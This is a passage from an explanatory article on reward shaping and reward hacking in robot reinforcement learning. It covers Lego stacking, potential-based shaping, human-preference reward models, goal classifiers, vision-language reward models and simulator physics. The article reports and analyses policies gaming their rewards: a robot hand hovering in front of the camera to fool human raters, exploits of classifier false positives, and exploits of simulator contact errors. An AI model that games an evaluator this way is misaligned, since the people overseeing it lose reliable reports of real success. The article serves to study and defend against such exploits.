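The brick's dimensions suggest where that gap was. A stacked brick has its bottom face 1.9 cm above the table, the height of the brick below. The grasping reward stops below 3 cm, so the arm has to lower the brick through about 1.1 cm in which it earns neither reward. This takes little time but is risky for an arm that still stacks badly. Suppose a failed attempt loses the brick for good. Holding it earns 0.25 per step and a successful stack earns 1, so trying to stack is worthwhile only if more than one attempt in four succeeds.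 If hovering next to the stacking place earns 0.5, more than half of the attempts have to succeed.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, notes that each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. The three failures with the Lego bricks fit that remark well. Leaving components out had its own cost, however, as the comparison of four rewards by Popov and colleagues showed:

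| Reward | Result when both bricks start on the table |
|---|---|
| Stack only | No progress |
| Grasp and stack | Learned to grasp, very slowly |
| Reach, grasp and stack | Learned to grasp much sooner, but got no further |
| All five components | Learned the full task |

With all their improvements, the researchers could train reliable stacking policies in fewer than 10 million steps, which would take 16 physical robots less than 10 hours. In a test of 1,000 random starting positions, trained policies grasped the brick in 99.2% of attempts and completed the stack in 95.5%. The researchers don't state which of their training methods produced these policies.

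One of those methods avoided shaping by changing where attempts began. A controller that could already stack ran for a random number of steps, and then the learning policy took over. Some attempts began with the brick almost in place, so a reward for stacking alone was enough. In every training run, the policy learned the task within a million steps. This method leaves no grasping reward to exploit, but it requires a person or an existing policy that can already do at least part of the task.

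### Paying for progress without paying for repetition

The robot earned the reward for the flipped brick again at every step. A similar fault appears in robot soccer, where a designer adds a small reward for touching the ball because a robot can't score without reaching it. In *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, Parr (2024) says the robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually and never trying to score. *Specification Gaming Examples* traces the case to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which gave the standard remedy.

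The remedy is to assign every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which says how promising the state is. When the robot moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the original reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, the robot gains the difference in potential when it moves to a more promising state and loses the same amount when it returns. Suppose the potential is 1 when the soccer robot touches the ball and 0 when it doesn't. The robot gains 1 when it touches the ball and loses 1 when it breaks contact, so vibrating against the ball earns nothing. With a plain bonus of 1 per touch, it loses nothing when it breaks contact, so each cycle earns 1.

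Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, slides presenting the paper by Ng and colleagues, works through an example with a row of four states and a goal at the right-hand end. Each step left or right along the row costs 1, and the final step to the goal earns 100. A designer who wants faster learning adds 3 for every step to the right along the row. A step right now earns 2 and a step left still costs 1, so going back and forth earns 1 each time. The alternative is to give the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well. A step right again earns 2, but a step left costs 4. Going back and forth loses 2, exactly as it did before the shaping. The totals for whole routes follow:

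| Route from the left-hand end | Original reward | With 3 for each step right | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Back and forth once, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Back and forth 50 times, then to the goal | −3 | 156 | 6 |

The potentials add 9 to every route, so the ranking doesn't change. With the bonus, the longest route ranks first, and an even longer one would rank above it. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal and didn't penalise it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

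The general proof takes one line. Over an attempt that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The policy doesn't choose the starting state $s_0$, so the last term is the same for every policy. The other term vanishes if the attempt goes on indefinitely with $\gamma$ below 1, or if the designer sets the potential to zero at the end. A robot task with a time limit needs the zero potential, since otherwise the arm could keep a small reward for finishing in a promising state. Shaping then changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

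Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of shaping reward may make a worse policy optimal if the designer knows nothing more about the task. A plain bonus is safe in some tasks, but the designer has to know enough about the task to show that it is.

The method would have removed the net reward for flipping the Lego brick, even with the wrong reference point. Suppose there is no discounting, and the potential is 0.25 while the brick's bottom face is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The arm gains 0.25 when it flips the brick, gains nothing while it waits, and loses the 0.25 at the end. In the illustrative table above, its total would fall from 32.5 to 0, the same as for an arm that never moved the brick, while stacking would still earn 1 per step.

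### Where the guarantee stops

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy of the original reward, so it protects the designer from mistakes in the shaping but can't correct a wrong success condition. If the arm in FetchPush can pass the test by shoving the table, and this is the fastest way to pass, then shoving the table remains the best policy after a designer adds a potential based on the block's distance from the target.

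The guarantee also concerns the best policy, which training may never find. Many learning algorithms estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial estimates already include the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which experience then corrects. A poor guess can slow learning and waste exploration, as Parr points out, but it doesn't change which policy is best. An arm with the faulty Lego potential might still flip the brick many times early in training.

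It is less clear how much roboticists use the method. Parr tells students that after the 1999 paper "everybody changed how they do shaping". But *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tested the method on a simulated running humanoid, reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct shaping without the guarantee. The second account probably describes robotics better, and the Lego reward is an example of direct shaping. In the humanoid experiments, potentials sped up learning only slightly, but they made the results less sensitive to how the researchers scaled the shaping terms. That matters for avoiding exploits, because a designer who balances five terms by trial and error has many chances to get the balance wrong.

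### When the sparse reward did better

Andrychowicz and colleagues cited the Lego reward, with its five terms that need careful weighting, as a reason to look for an alternative. Their paper on hindsight experience replay, which rescores failed attempts as successes at reaching other targets, compared shaped and sparse rewards directly. A simulated Fetch arm had to push a box, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The shaped rewards had the form

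$$r = \lambda\,|g - s_{\text{object}}|^p - |g - s'_{\text{object}}|^p,$$

where $g$ is the target and the two object positions are those before and after the action. With $\lambda = 0$ the arm is paid for being close to the target, and with $\lambda = 1$ for getting closer.

None of these rewards solved any of the three tasks, with or without hindsight experience replay. The researchers also tried rescaling the distances, limiting large ones, and rewarding the gripper for approaching the object, but none of these changes helped. With the sparse reward and hindsight experience replay, the arm solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

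The researchers offered two reasons. The first was the large gap between the reward and the success condition, which only checks whether the object is close enough at the end. In an illustrative attempt of 50 steps, the box starts 30 cm from the target, and the reward at each step is minus the squared distance in metres, the best of the shaped rewards they tried. A policy that knocks the box to 8 cm from the target after 10 steps and leaves it there scores about −1.2. A policy that takes 20 steps to bring it to 2 cm scores about −1.8. The experiment counted a push as successful within 7 cm, so the first policy fails despite its higher score.

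Their other explanation was that shaped rewards penalise the arm for moving the box the wrong way, which discourages exploration. In some experiments, the arm learned not to touch the box at all. Using the squared distance as the penalty makes this outcome especially likely. If the box is 20 cm from the target, the penalty for leaving it there is 0.04 per step. A clumsy push might move it 5 cm closer, which reduces the penalty to 0.0225, or 5 cm further away, which increases it to 0.0625. If both are equally likely, the average penalty is 0.0425, so an arm that can't yet aim does better by keeping still. The sparse reward doesn't penalise a bad push, and hindsight experience replay turns it into a useful example.

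These results are strong evidence against simple distance rewards with this algorithm, but they don't show that shaping fails in general. Andrychowicz and colleagues acknowledged that the Lego arm learned its full task with a more elaborate shaped reward. They also didn't test potential-based shaping in its proper form. With $\lambda = 1$, their reward looks like a difference of potentials, but it leaves out the discount factor and replaces the success reward instead of adding to it. They concluded that every problem has some reward that makes it easy, but that finding it takes a lot of knowledge about the task and may not be much easier than programming the movements directly.

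### Rewards written by language models

Language models offer an easier way to put that knowledge into a reward. Eureka (2023) is the best-known early system in which a language model writes reward functions as code, and DrEureka (2024) extended the approach to policies meant for physical robots. *RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists several others, including Text2Reward, REvolve and ORSO, which differ in how they write, refine or select rewards.

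In the basic loop, the language model receives a description of the task and of the quantities the simulator can measure, and writes several candidate rewards. The system trains a policy with each candidate and scores the policies. The model then revises the candidates based on the scores, and the loop repeats or returns the best candidate.

The scores have to come from a separate fitness measure, such as the success rate, because each candidate reward has its own scale. Otherwise, a reward that gives 100 points for every touch would beat one that gives 1 point for a finished stack. The fitness measure therefore serves as the success condition, and its faults affect the whole search. Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a policy that flips the brick, and the fitness measure counts a flip as a lift. Among 20 candidates, the chance that at least one flips the brick is $1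 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If flipping is easier than lifting, that candidate will probably get the highest score, and the model will use it as the starting point for the next round. A person writing one reward by hand would run into the exploit less often, though they could make the same mistake in the fitness measure.

Wu and colleagues studied how the best candidate reward can change during training. A reward for rough progress helps early in training but may later draw the policy away from the task, as the grasping reward did when the Lego arm held on to its brick. A reward that stays close to the task may give the policy nothing to learn from at the start. Their method, RHyVE, pauses training at several points, copies the current policy once for each candidate, and briefly trains each copy with its own candidate. It then compares all the copies on one common measure. If the same candidate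 keeps scoring best, RHyVE uses it alone. If a different candidate moves ahead and stays there, RHyVE switches to it, and if the results are unclear, it avoids switching. The amount of extra training grows with the number of pauses, candidates and training steps per copy, so the method suits small sets of candidates.

They tested it mainly on FrankaCabinet, a simulated manipulation task in which success is rare, with three candidate rewards. Early comparisons were unstable or favoured the reward for rough progress, and a different candidate became the clear winner only later. The table gives averages over eight runs for four ways of using the rewards:

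| Training schedule on FrankaCabinet | Peak success | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Short warm-up on rough progress, then the task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up twice as long, then the task reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Short warm-up, then the task reward with a potential | 0.314 | 0.036 |

The short warm-up helped, but under every schedule policies lost much of their skill by the end of training. In the last row, the potential came from the policy's own estimates of future reward at the switch. Potential-based shaping works best when the potential is close to the true value of each state, and Wu and colleagues warn that estimates from a half-trained learner can add stale or noisy signals. The results varied a lot between runs, and the researchers don't claim that the short warm-up is best in general.

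When language models wrote the rewards, the benefit of the short warm-up depended on the set of candidates. The warm-up raised peak success from 0.145 to 0.207 in a set that people had lightly curated, and from 0.211 to 0.639 in a set with minimal filtering. Eight runs per schedule are too few to conclude that curation does harm, but they provide no evidence that a quick look at the code is enough to pick out good rewards. These figures also measure success at the task as scored, so we can't tell from them whether some of the successful policies used unintended means.

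A designer can ask the language model to include safety terms, such as a penalty for sudden movements or excessive force. These can protect the hardware and the surroundings, but they rule out only violent exploits. Flipping the brick would stay within a force limit more easily than the intended lift, because tipping a brick takes about half the upward force of picking it up.

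## Judging success from images

Without a simulator's exact coordinates, a person or a learned model usually has to judge from camera images whether a robot has done its task. A policy can then earn its reward by making the task look done on camera, even if the object hasn't moved.

### Why pictures replace coordinates

Researchers can sometimes measure success on a physical robot with special sensors. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) mentions thermal cameras that track liquids, motion-capture systems that track objects, and accelerometers that show whether a door is open. But each new task needs new equipment. An ordinary camera works for many tasks, and most people can see whether a mug is on a coaster more easily than they can write a program to check it.

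A training run on a real robot produces tens or hundreds of thousands of images, too many for people to check. Developers therefore ask people to judge a small share of them and train a model to predict how people would judge the rest. The reward then depends on both the human judgements and the model's predictions, and either can be wrong.

A camera image also loses depth. If a point lies $X$ cm to the right of the camera's axis and $Z$ cm in front of the camera, its horizontal position in the picture is

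$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z},$$

where $f$ depends on the lens. In an illustrative scene, an object is 10 cm to the right and 100 cm away, and a gripper is 5 cm to the right and 50 cm away. Both have $X/Z = 0.1$, so the gripper appears to be on top of the object although they are half a metre apart. The gripper looks twice as large as it would beside the object, but this only helps a viewer who knows how large it should look.

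### The hand in front of the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed a way to train a policy when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a reward for it. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or says that they can't compare them. A neural network called the reward model learns to assign a number to each moment, so that the clips people prefer get higher totals. If the two clips have totals $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

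$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

If the first clip's total is 2 higher than the second's, $P$ is 88%. People also make occasional mistakes in obvious cases, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the prediction to 84%. The policy trains on the reward model's scores while the person continues to compare clips. The algorithm selects new pairs of clips on which several versions of the reward model disagree.

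This saves a lot of human time. With 700 comparisons, policies nearly matched those trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, describes a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, and the resulting backflips were less elegant.

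The announcement also describes the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera and only appeared to grasp an object. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to the single camera view. OpenAI reports addressing the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. The announcement does not give the number of training runs or the success rate for grasping before or after the change.

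The geometry of the scene may explain why hovering was rewarded. Early in training, most clips probably showed the hand moving around away from the object. A clip in which the hand covered the object in the image would look closer to a grasp, so a person would prefer it. If the hand then moved along the line of sight towards the object, the image would hardly change, so the person would have little reason to prefer the new clip. The robot would therefore get almost no extra reward for learning the difficult part of grasping, reaching the right depth and closing its fingers around the object.

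Better measurements might not have helped the reward model. In the backflip task, the robot's observations are numbers such as its height, while the person sees a video. If the grasping task worked the same way, the reward model could have received the exact positions of the hand and the object. It would still have learned to reward hovering, because the person's answers favoured it.

A reward model can be wrong even when every comparison it learns from is right. In one experiment by Christiano and colleagues, a program compared clips of the video game Pong according to the true score. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from those early clips. Collecting comparisons throughout training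 can fill such gaps, but a person who mistakes hovering for grasping will probably keep making the same mistake.

A second camera would deal with the cause more directly. A side view would show the gap between the hovering hand and the object. The two cameras' lines of sight cross at the object, so the hand can cover the object in both views only if it is close to it. The hand could still touch the object without holding it, so the evaluators would also need to see the hand lift it. People would have to watch a second view, and a physical robot would need another camera to be installed and maintained.

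### Classifiers trained on pictures of success

A goal classifier requires less human input during training. The user supplies images of the finished task, and a neural network learns to estimate the probability $p$ that a new image shows success. Singh and colleagues use $\log p$ as the reward, which is −4.6 when $p$ is 0.01, −0.7 when it is 0.5 and 0 when it is 1. If $p$ rises smoothly as a mug approaches its coaster, the reward also increases with partial progress.

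In the basic version, the user also supplies images of failures, called negatives, and the classifier stays fixed while the policy trains. The policy can reach states unlike any in the training images, where the classifier may wrongly give a high probability of success. According to Singh and colleagues, a fixed classifier avoids this only if the negatives cover every state the robot could reach.

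No user could collect such a set. Each camera image in their experiments has 84 by 84 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 21,168 numbers. Training controls the classifier's output only for the training images and others like them. For other images, the output depends on whichever pattern happened to separate successes from failures in training. Suppose the arm is next to the mug in every negative and drawn back in every goal image. The position of the arm then separates the two sets perfectly, so a robot that draws back its arm and leaves the mug beside the coaster could get a success probability of almost 1.

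An untrained robot might rarely produce such an image, but training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives one image in 1,000 a very high score, and random movements put the mug on the coaster in one image in 100,000. At one image per step, the roughly 6,200 steps of the real mug experiment would produce about six false successes and probably no real one. The algorithm would learn from the false ones, even though the classifier had scored about 99.9% of the images correctly.

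Singh and colleagues also tried a reward that ignored the object. A robot had to drape a cloth over a box, but they rewarded it for moving its gripper towards a target position. The gripper went straight there without draping the cloth properly. This reward was hand-written, but a classifier that had learned to use only the arm's features would allow the same solution.

### Adding negatives and asking questions

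One remedy, used in VICE (variational inverse control with events), is to keep retraining the classifier with the policy's own images as negatives. When a policy finds a misleading image and repeats it, that image appears more often among the negatives, and the classifier scores it lower.

VICE also labels the policy's real successes as negatives, but they can still score higher than the false ones. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of positives and negatives, its ideal output for a certain kind of image is

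$$p = \frac{g}{g + q},$$

where $g$ is the share of the goal images that are of this kind and $q$ is the share of the policy's images. Suppose, for illustration, that all goal images show the mug on the coaster, while 80% of the policy's images show this and 20% show only the misleading arm position. The mug on the coaster gets $1/(1 + 0.8)$, or 0.56, and the misleading position gets 0.

A classifier trained on only a few goal images may memorise them and reject real successes that look slightly different. Robohub's *End to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* says VICE needs thousands of goal images at the start, and Singh and colleagues mention about 50,000 as typical when the robot works from images.

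They therefore made their algorithm ask a person, at fixed intervals, whether the image with the highest success probability since the last question actually shows success. Asking about the images on which the classifier is least certain, a common approach, didn't work well. Training leads the policy towards images with high scores, which include any false positives, so asking about these images is more likely to uncover an exploit.

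Singh and colleagues tested both remedies on a physical arm with seven joints, using only camera images as input. They supplied 80 goal images for each task and gave each trained policy ten trials. The table shows the success rates:

| Task | Training time | Questions asked | Plain classifier | Policy's images as negatives | Questions only | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
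| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The questions covered at most 0.4% of the steps in each run, so this remedy takes little effort. But ten trials are too few to establish a precise success rate. A policy with a true success rate of 74% would pass all ten about one time in 20.

The plain classifier's zeros also don't show how often policies exploited it. In simulated versions of similar tasks, Singh and colleagues trained some policies on the exact sparse reward, which has no false positives. Most of those runs also failed at opening a door and picking up a tennis ball, presumably because the robot succeeded too rarely to learn. Policies trained with the plain classifier may have failed partly for the same reason. They also found that smoothing the classifier's output helped greatly on those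 two tasks, so better shaping may account for some of the improvement.

Asking a person whether the robot succeeded works only if the person can see the answer in the image. Someone shown the hovering hand might well say it had grasped the object, and the algorithm would then add the image to its examples of success.

### How a small error rate grows

The following figures are illustrative. A success detector accepts every real success and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. If a policy succeeds in 20% of 1,000 attempts, the detector rewards 200 real successes and 40 of the 800 failures. One rewarded attempt in six is therefore false. With $s$ for the true success rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate, the false share is

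$$\frac{f(1-s)}{s + f(1-s)}.$$

The same detector causes more trouble when the policy is worse:

| True success rate | Real successes in 1,000 attempts | False successes | False share of rewarded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | about 50 | 83% |
| 5% | 50 | about 48 | 49% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 17% |
| 75% | 750 | about 13 | 2% |

The effect of the detector's errors depends on whether the policy can repeat them. If the detector accepts each failure with a 5% chance regardless of what the robot did, no behaviour makes a false positive more likely, and real success remains the best way to earn reward. But if the detector always accepts a certain hand position as success, the policy can learn to produce that position.

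Suppose that in each round of training, the policy imitates its rewarded attempts. An imitation of a real success earns a reward half the time, while an imitation of a false one earns it 95% of the time. If the ratio of false to real successes starts at 1 to 5, it grows by a factor of 1.9 in each round. False successes outnumber real ones after three rounds and make up more than 99% of rewarded attempts after ten. This wouldn't happen if practice made the real method more reliable quickly enough.

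A policy that always repeats one of the detector's false positives scores 100% without ever succeeding. The detector judged 96% of attempts correctly at the start and now judges none correctly, although it hasn't changed. An error rate measured on one policy's attempts therefore may not hold for a policy that trains against the detector.

### Vision-language models as reward models

Training a separate classifier for each task takes work, so researchers have turned to vision-language models, large networks that take images or video and text as input and answer in text. The model receives a video of the attempt and the written instruction, and returns a score. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 such models in *RoboReward* and trained two of their own.

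The scale runs from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for a final state that meets every requirement. It was chosen after experiments in simulation, where policies learned much better from a trained model's progress scores than from a trained model's judgments of success or failure. The score depends only on the final state, so a can pushed into place would normally score as well as one carried there.

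Training a reward model requires examples of failure, but most large robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues created failures from successes in two ways. They cut videos short so that the task was unfinished, and they paired complete videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt at cleaning the pot. They compare this to the reverse of hindsight experience replay, which turns failures into successes. For the smaller of their two models, these examples reduced the average error on the whole test from 1.45 points to 0.85.

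The average error is the mean distance between the model's score and the correct one. The test contained 2,831 videos with labels that people had checked:

| Model | Average error on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the weakest | 1.61 |

These models date from 2025 or January 2026, and newer ones may do better. The errors varied widely with the robot and the scene. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one laboratory's videos and 1.37 on another's. RoboReward 8B, the best model overall, had an error of 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels.

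An average error doesn't show how easily a policy could exploit the model. Suppose one model scores 40 of 100 attempts as 4 instead of 5, and another scores 10 of 100 as 5 instead of 1. Both have an average error of 0.4, but only the second gives full marks to complete failures. The artificial failures are also unlike exploits, because they come from videos of robots doing some task properly. The dataset does include real failures by trained policies, but those policies hadn't trained against this reward model. The dataset therefore lacks negative examples like those VICE collects from the policy's own attempts.

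Lee and colleagues then trained policies on a physical arm with three sources of reward. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations, and each training run lasted 6,000 steps. The success rates come from 20 trials per task:

| Source of reward | Toy monkey placed on a towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
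| A person | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate reward model led to the better policy on both tasks. In simulation, the researchers also found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it. Average error is therefore a useful first check on a reward model, though it can hide exploitable mistakes. The comparison with the person is less certain because 50% and 75% are only 10 and 15 successes in 20 trials.

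The lower success rates could mean that the policies exploited the reward models, or that the models failed to reward real successes, which also slows learning. Comparing the models' scores with the true outcomes during training would distinguish the two. If a policy is exploiting its reward model, the scores rise while true success stays flat or falls, whereas a model that misses successes gives low scores to attempts that worked.

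At this scale, it may still be practical for a person to judge every attempt. An attempt lasted at most 70 steps, so 6,000 steps could require as few as 86 judgments, one per attempt. Automatic reward models become more attractive when developers train many robots on many tasks.

Other groups are building similar models, and *Large Reward Models* (2026) cites several of them. Robometer learns by comparing trajectories, much as people compared clips in Christiano and colleagues' work. Robo-Dopamine scores progress during an attempt, so it has the benefits and risks of other shaped rewards. RoboReward gives one score at the end.

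### Generated videos that score well

Some recent systems train on videos that no camera recorded. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next in a scene, often as video, and some developers use such models as learned simulators. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained world models to generate videos of robot tasks, using the scores of two general-purpose video reward models, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. They found four patterns in which a video scored well without showing the task done properly:

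| Pattern | What the video does | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| Visual occlusion | Hides physical defects behind blur, shadows or objects | 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality |
| Motion degradation | Shows little or no movement | 2.76 out of 5 for matching the instruction |
| Background simplification | Leaves out detail that would be hard to generate | 0.80 out of 1 for visual quality |
| Physical invalidation | Appears to follow the instruction but breaks physical laws | 3.0 out of 5 for physics |

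The first pattern resembles the hand in front of the camera, since both hide the part of the scene that would reveal the failure. The four cases clearly show what the two reward models miss, but they are weaker evidence of exploitation because they don't show that the world models learned to take advantage of it. Scores of 2.76 and 3.0 out of 5 are moderate, and a visual quality score isn't meant to measure whether a robot has done its task. Li, Lin and colleagues also report that the rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range during training. If training had strongly reinforced these patterns, the rewards should have risen.

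Their remedy separates what the video shows from what the task requires. A vision-language model first describes 32 frames without seeing the instruction, so that it is less likely to report what it expects to see. It then turns the instruction into a fixed list of requirements and compares the two. In doubtful cases, it looks again at selected frames, with help from software that tracks moving points. Fixed rules convert its findings into a reward:

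$$R = (0.7\,T + 0.2\,P + 0.1\,V)(0.5 + 0.5\,P),$$

where $T$, $P$ and $V$ are scores of up to 1 for task completion, physical plausibility and visual quality. By this formula alone, a clear and plausible video in which the robot does nothing would earn 0.3. An additional rule therefore sets the reward to zero if the task has failed or if the video doesn't show the essential part.

In tests on fixed sets of videos, Li, Lin and colleagues found that this system gave fewer undeserved rewards to failures and to videos that didn't show the outcome. They had revised it through 16 versions using 100 ordinary videos and 80 exploits and control cases. They say that results on these videos don't establish how it would perform on new ones. The system also needs several model calls for each video, so each reward takes more computation than a single score.

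The rule about hidden outcomes would have denied the hovering hand a reward if the model recognised that the grasp was out of sight. It could also withhold reward from a real grasp, because a hand often covers the object it is holding. A designer using this rule on a physical robot would need a camera angle, or a later moment in the task, that shows a real success.

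## Simulated physics that a robot can exploit

A success test that uses exact object positions from a simulator avoids the errors of cameras and of models trained to judge success, but the simulator only approximates physics, especially contact between objects. A policy can pass the test by exploiting errors in the simulated physics, for example by letting two solid parts overlap, and then fail on a physical robot.

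### How a simulator computes contact

A simulator advances time in steps, which last 0.002 seconds in FetchPush. If it checks for contact only once per step, objects can start to overlap between checks. A block falling at 1 m/s moves 2 mm per step, so it can be 1 mm above the table at one step and 1 mm inside it at the next.

The simplest correction treats the overlap as a compressed spring. With $d$ for the depth of the overlap and $k$ for the stiffness of the spring, the restoring force and the stored energy are

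$$F = kd \qquad\qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}kd^2.$$

With a stiffness of 100,000 N/m and an overlap of 1 mm, the force is 100 N and the spring stores 0.05 J, enough to lift a 50 g block about 10 cm. Normally the arm would supply that energy by doing 0.05 J of work to press the block into the table against the spring. But if the block entered the table between two time steps, nothing resisted it on the way in, so the simulation added 0.05 J that no work supplied.

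Long time steps can increase the gain. Suppose the simulator calculates the 100 N force once and applies it for the whole 0.002-second step. The block then leaves the table at 4 m/s and rises about 80 cm. A real spring would stop pushing after the first millimetre. With much shorter steps, the simulator would recalculate the force as the overlap shrank, and the block would rise about 10 cm.

A stiffer spring keeps overlaps smaller but needs shorter steps. For a block of mass $m$ on such a spring, a common method of updating speeds and positions is stable only if

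$$\Delta t < 2\sqrt{m/k},$$

which is about 0.0014 seconds here. Making the spring 100 times stiffer would require steps a tenth as long, and so ten times as much computation.

Instead of springs, other simulators use contact forces that satisfy three conditions at once: the gap between two bodies is never negative, the force only pushes, and the force is zero unless the gap is zero. *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that accurate simulation of complicated parts can involve 1,000 to 10,000 contact points for each pair of bodies, and the simulator has to solve a problem of this kind at each point. Training needs simulations that run faster than real time, so simulators compute only approximate solutions, and small overlaps remain.

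### Free energy and leaky walls

Suppose a designer rewards an arm for each decision it makes while a block is more than 5 cm above the table. A block that shoots up 80 cm stays above that height for almost 0.8 seconds, which is about 20 decisions if the arm makes 25 per second. An arm that learned to knock the block into the table again each time it landed could collect most of the available reward without ever grasping it. This example is hypothetical, but researchers who breed simulated creatures have encountered the same mechanism.

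Lehman and colleagues recount how Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied creatures in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Some creatures shrank to a handful of cells, which made the steps so long and the simulation so inaccurate that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The correcting force then pushed those cells up, and the creatures vibrated quickly across the ground. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, changed how the simulator set its time step and added damping, which drains energy from motion, wherever a creature touched the ground.

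Energy can also appear without any contact. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims bred virtual swimmers in a simulator that used the Euler method, which treats speed and force as constant during each step. If a body part swings back and forth $f$ times a second as if on a spring, this method multiplies its energy at every step by

$$1 + (2\pi f\,\Delta t)^2.$$

For example, with time steps of 0.001 seconds, a part that swings once a second gains about 4% more energy in one second, while a part that swings ten times a second ends up with about 50 times its original energy. This is consistent with Sims's creatures reaching unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts.

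A simulator also needs a rule for which direction to push overlapping bodies apart, and a simple one is to push them along the shortest way out. Suppose an arm presses the corner of a part into a wall 4 mm thick. While the corner is less than 2 mm deep, the simulator pushes it back. Past that depth, the far side is closer, so the simulator pushes the corner through the wall. At the stiffness used above, the arm would need 200 N to get the corner that deep. A fast swing would need less force, because a corner moving at 3 m/s travels 6 mm in one time step and can skip the wall entirely.

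Simulated agents have also exploited a flaw in MuJoCo, the physics engine that FetchPush uses. Dharna and colleagues describe a game of hide-and-seek in which Baker and colleagues (2020) trained two teams of agents. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at an angle that sent it through the wall, so that the seekers couldn't use it. The reward for staying hidden matched what the researchers wanted, but the contact physics was faulty.

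The seekers used a different loophole, climbing onto a box and "surfing" on it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the software let an agent apply a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground. Simulating contact forces more accurately wouldn't have prevented this. A simulated hand could have the same problem if its designer controls it by applying forces directly to it, without modelling the arm that would have to produce them.

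Safety limits can also fail through numerical errors. Lehman and colleagues report a 1997 case in which Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and scored it partly on keeping the forces low. Some solutions produced forces too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero, so these solutions received perfect scores for gentle braking. A penalty on a robot's contact force would have the same weakness if the force could overflow.

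### Overlapping parts in assembly

Small overlaps between simulated parts matter most when the parts have to fit together closely. Tang and colleagues trained a simulated Franka robot arm to fit gears onto shafts and to put pegs 8 to 16 mm wide into holes with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. Their simulator ran at 120 steps per second, so a peg moving sideways at 10 cm/s would travel 0.8 mm in a single step, more than the clearance. A peg that was 1 mm off-centre could slide into the simulated hole by slightly overlapping the wall, while a real one would catch on the rim.

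The success condition could not distinguish a proper insertion from one that exploited the simulator, because it checked only the positions of the parts. The bottom of the peg had to be within 3 mm of the bottom of the hole in height, and reference points on the two parts had to be close together. The published tolerance for those points is 10 cm, much wider than any of the holes. If that figure is correct, a peg pushed down through solid material beside the hole would also have passed.

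A common way to shape the reward is to mark reference points on each part and reward the robot for bringing them together. If all the points lie along the peg's long axis, the robot earns the same reward however far it twists a rectangular peg around that axis, even though the peg fits only at certain angles. Adding points on other axes fixes this, but with a round peg it penalises the robot for twists that don't affect the fit.

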